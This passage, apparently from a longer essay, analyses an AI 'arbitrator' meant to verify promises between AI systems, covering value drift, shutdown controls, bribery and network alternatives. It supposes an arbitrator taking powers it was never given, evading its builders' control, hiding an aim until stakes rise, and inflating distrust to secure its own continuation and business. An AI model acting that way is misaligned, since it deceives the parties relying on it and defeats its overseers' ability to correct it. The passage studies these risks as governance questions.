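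They think it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate drift from within. As with a panel of judges, voting can't correct a change that affects every copy. They suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid inputs that systematically mislead the copies. In the extreme case, it would halt philosophical inquiry, or even technological progress, so that nothing could unsettle its values.

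That would be a large sacrifice for an arbitrator of promises, and it conflicts with Leskelä's design, in which the arbitrator must keep growing to stay ahead of the systems it examines. A fresh copy of the original would have the right values but might be too weak to recognise a newer system's deception, and a stronger successor would no longer be the system that the builders tested. The builders could require that all of them approve each successor and let the old version examine the new one. But the old version would then be judging a system more capable than itself, which is the task for which the builders wanted a superior arbitrator.

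A perfectly stable arbitrator would also preserve any mistakes in its design. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a lasting institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. An arbitrator whose mandate expires after a fixed period would be safer in this respect, since its builders would have to agree to renew it, but it would be less useful for promises meant to last longer than the mandate.

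### An enforcer that nobody can dismiss

An institution that can punish any member can also resist being replaced. Finnveden and colleagues describe how one with uncontested economic and military dominance could keep its position by making loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else, watching potential opponents, and stopping them from building weapons or a rival institution. The abilities that would let it enforce a treaty reliably would also keep it in place if it enforced the wrong treaty.

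Who controls the arbitrator at the start therefore matters a lot. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that an AGI built by a private company would by default answer to the chief executive or to the company's governance rules. In the second case, the chief executive might still outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it. This is a reasoned worry, not a finding, but it applies to Leskelä's first route, in which AI companies build the arbitrator. Several companies would be less likely than one to build an arbitrator loyal to a single executive, but they could still build one that favours them over everyone else.

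Leskelä avoids much of the danger by having the arbitrator verify promises without punishing breaches. She notes that a body that could punish everyone would end the coexistence of several independent powers, which is the situation she set out to study. Systems with unusual preferences should also find a verifier easier to accept, because they need only believe that they will benefit from being able to make credible promises.

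Her arbitrator would have a narrow mandate, but it would probably also have vastly more computing power than any of the systems it examines, and those systems would keep adding more. It might therefore be able to take powers that its builders never gave it. Its verdicts alone could do serious damage, since a system that it falsely called insincere would lose access to every deal that depends on the arbitrator's approval.

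The builders could run the arbitrator on computers they control, so that they could shut it down. If each of five builders could stop the whole system by switching off its own computers, any of them could block a verdict it disliked. If stopping the system took three of the five, no builder could block a verdict alone, but a majority could still protect one another at the expense of the rest. The builders could stop a misbehaving arbitrator only if they noticed its misconduct before it found a way around their control.

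### Rivals and networks

Competition between arbitrators would give the systems an alternative to any one arbitrator. A borrower who plans to cheat would look for the most lenient one, so the lender must also agree to the choice. Both parties must likewise agree to use the American Arbitration Association's tool. The competing arbitrators would have to be independent in practice, because arbitrators trained in similar ways might make the same mistakes.

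Leskelä also outlines an alternative with no central arbitrator. AI systems A and B may trust each other because they share many components, and B and C because they have a long history together. A and C can then make a deal through B. Larger networks could link systems that know nothing about each other, much as letters linked the Maghribi traders, and members could sell one another the service of checking promises. She calls this a rough sketch and says the path from it to a realistic scenario is shaky.

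She mentions the Myerson value, a formula from cooperative game theory that divides a gain among members of a network and rewards those who connect the others. Suppose a deal between A and C is worth 60. If they can reach each other only through B, each of the three gets 20, because the deal needs all three. If D can also connect them, B and D get 5 each, and A and C get 25 each.

Competition thus saves A and C money but leaves each go-between with less to lose by taking a bribe. By the bribe inequality, at δ = 0.9, a go-between who earns 20 a round can resist a bribe of up to 180, while one who earns 5 can resist only 45. Having rival arbitrators makes it easier to leave a bad one, but each may be cheaper to bribe. The parties could require both go-betweens to vouch for a deal, so that anyone corrupting it would have to bribe both. But each go-between could then block the deal, and so demand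 more than 5.

### Honesty without future fees

The bribe calculation assumes that the enforcer cares about money. Leskelä's arbitrator would probably have no goals beyond its task. If so, bribes wouldn't tempt it, and future fees would give it no reason to be honest. The builders would depend instead on the values they had trained into it, which is a version of Hurwicz's suggestion that some guardians are honest by character.

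Unlike fear of losing business, trained honesty wouldn't weaken when someone offers a larger bribe, when customers are unlikely to find out, or when the arbitrator is about to close. A human official who sincerely believes in the rules may still want status or a comfortable retirement. Finnveden and colleagues argue that designers who understood how to give an AI particular goals could make it pursue them more single-mindedly than most people can.

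It is hard to know whether the training worked. Customers can estimate what a fee is worth to an enforcer and stop dealing with it when the likely bribe is larger, but they can't estimate the strength of its honesty in the same way. Good conduct in small cases is limited evidence, because an arbitrator with a hidden aim could behave well until a case was important enough to risk exposure. Leskelä makes this point about trading partners, noting that when stakes rise over time, most systems have reason to be honest while little is at risk, whatever they plan to do later.

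An arbitrator might also develop an interest in its own business, even if nobody intended it to. It needs contributions to grow, and it must continue to exist to do its task. It may then gain by calling too many systems untrustworthy, because parties pay for more checks when they are afraid of being cheated. Peppe profited from distrust in a similar way. The builders could reduce this temptation by giving the arbitrator a fixed budget, regardless of the number of examinations or their results.

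Somebody also has to run the arbitrator's computers, and this operator may care about money even if the arbitrator doesn't. A cheat could pay the operator to swap the software or alter the verdict before the other party receives it. Secure hardware and several operators who check each other's results would make this harder. The parties could also require each operator to put down a deposit larger than any likely bribe, which the operator would lose if caught tampering. Future fees would still matter, because they would give operators another reason not to tamper.
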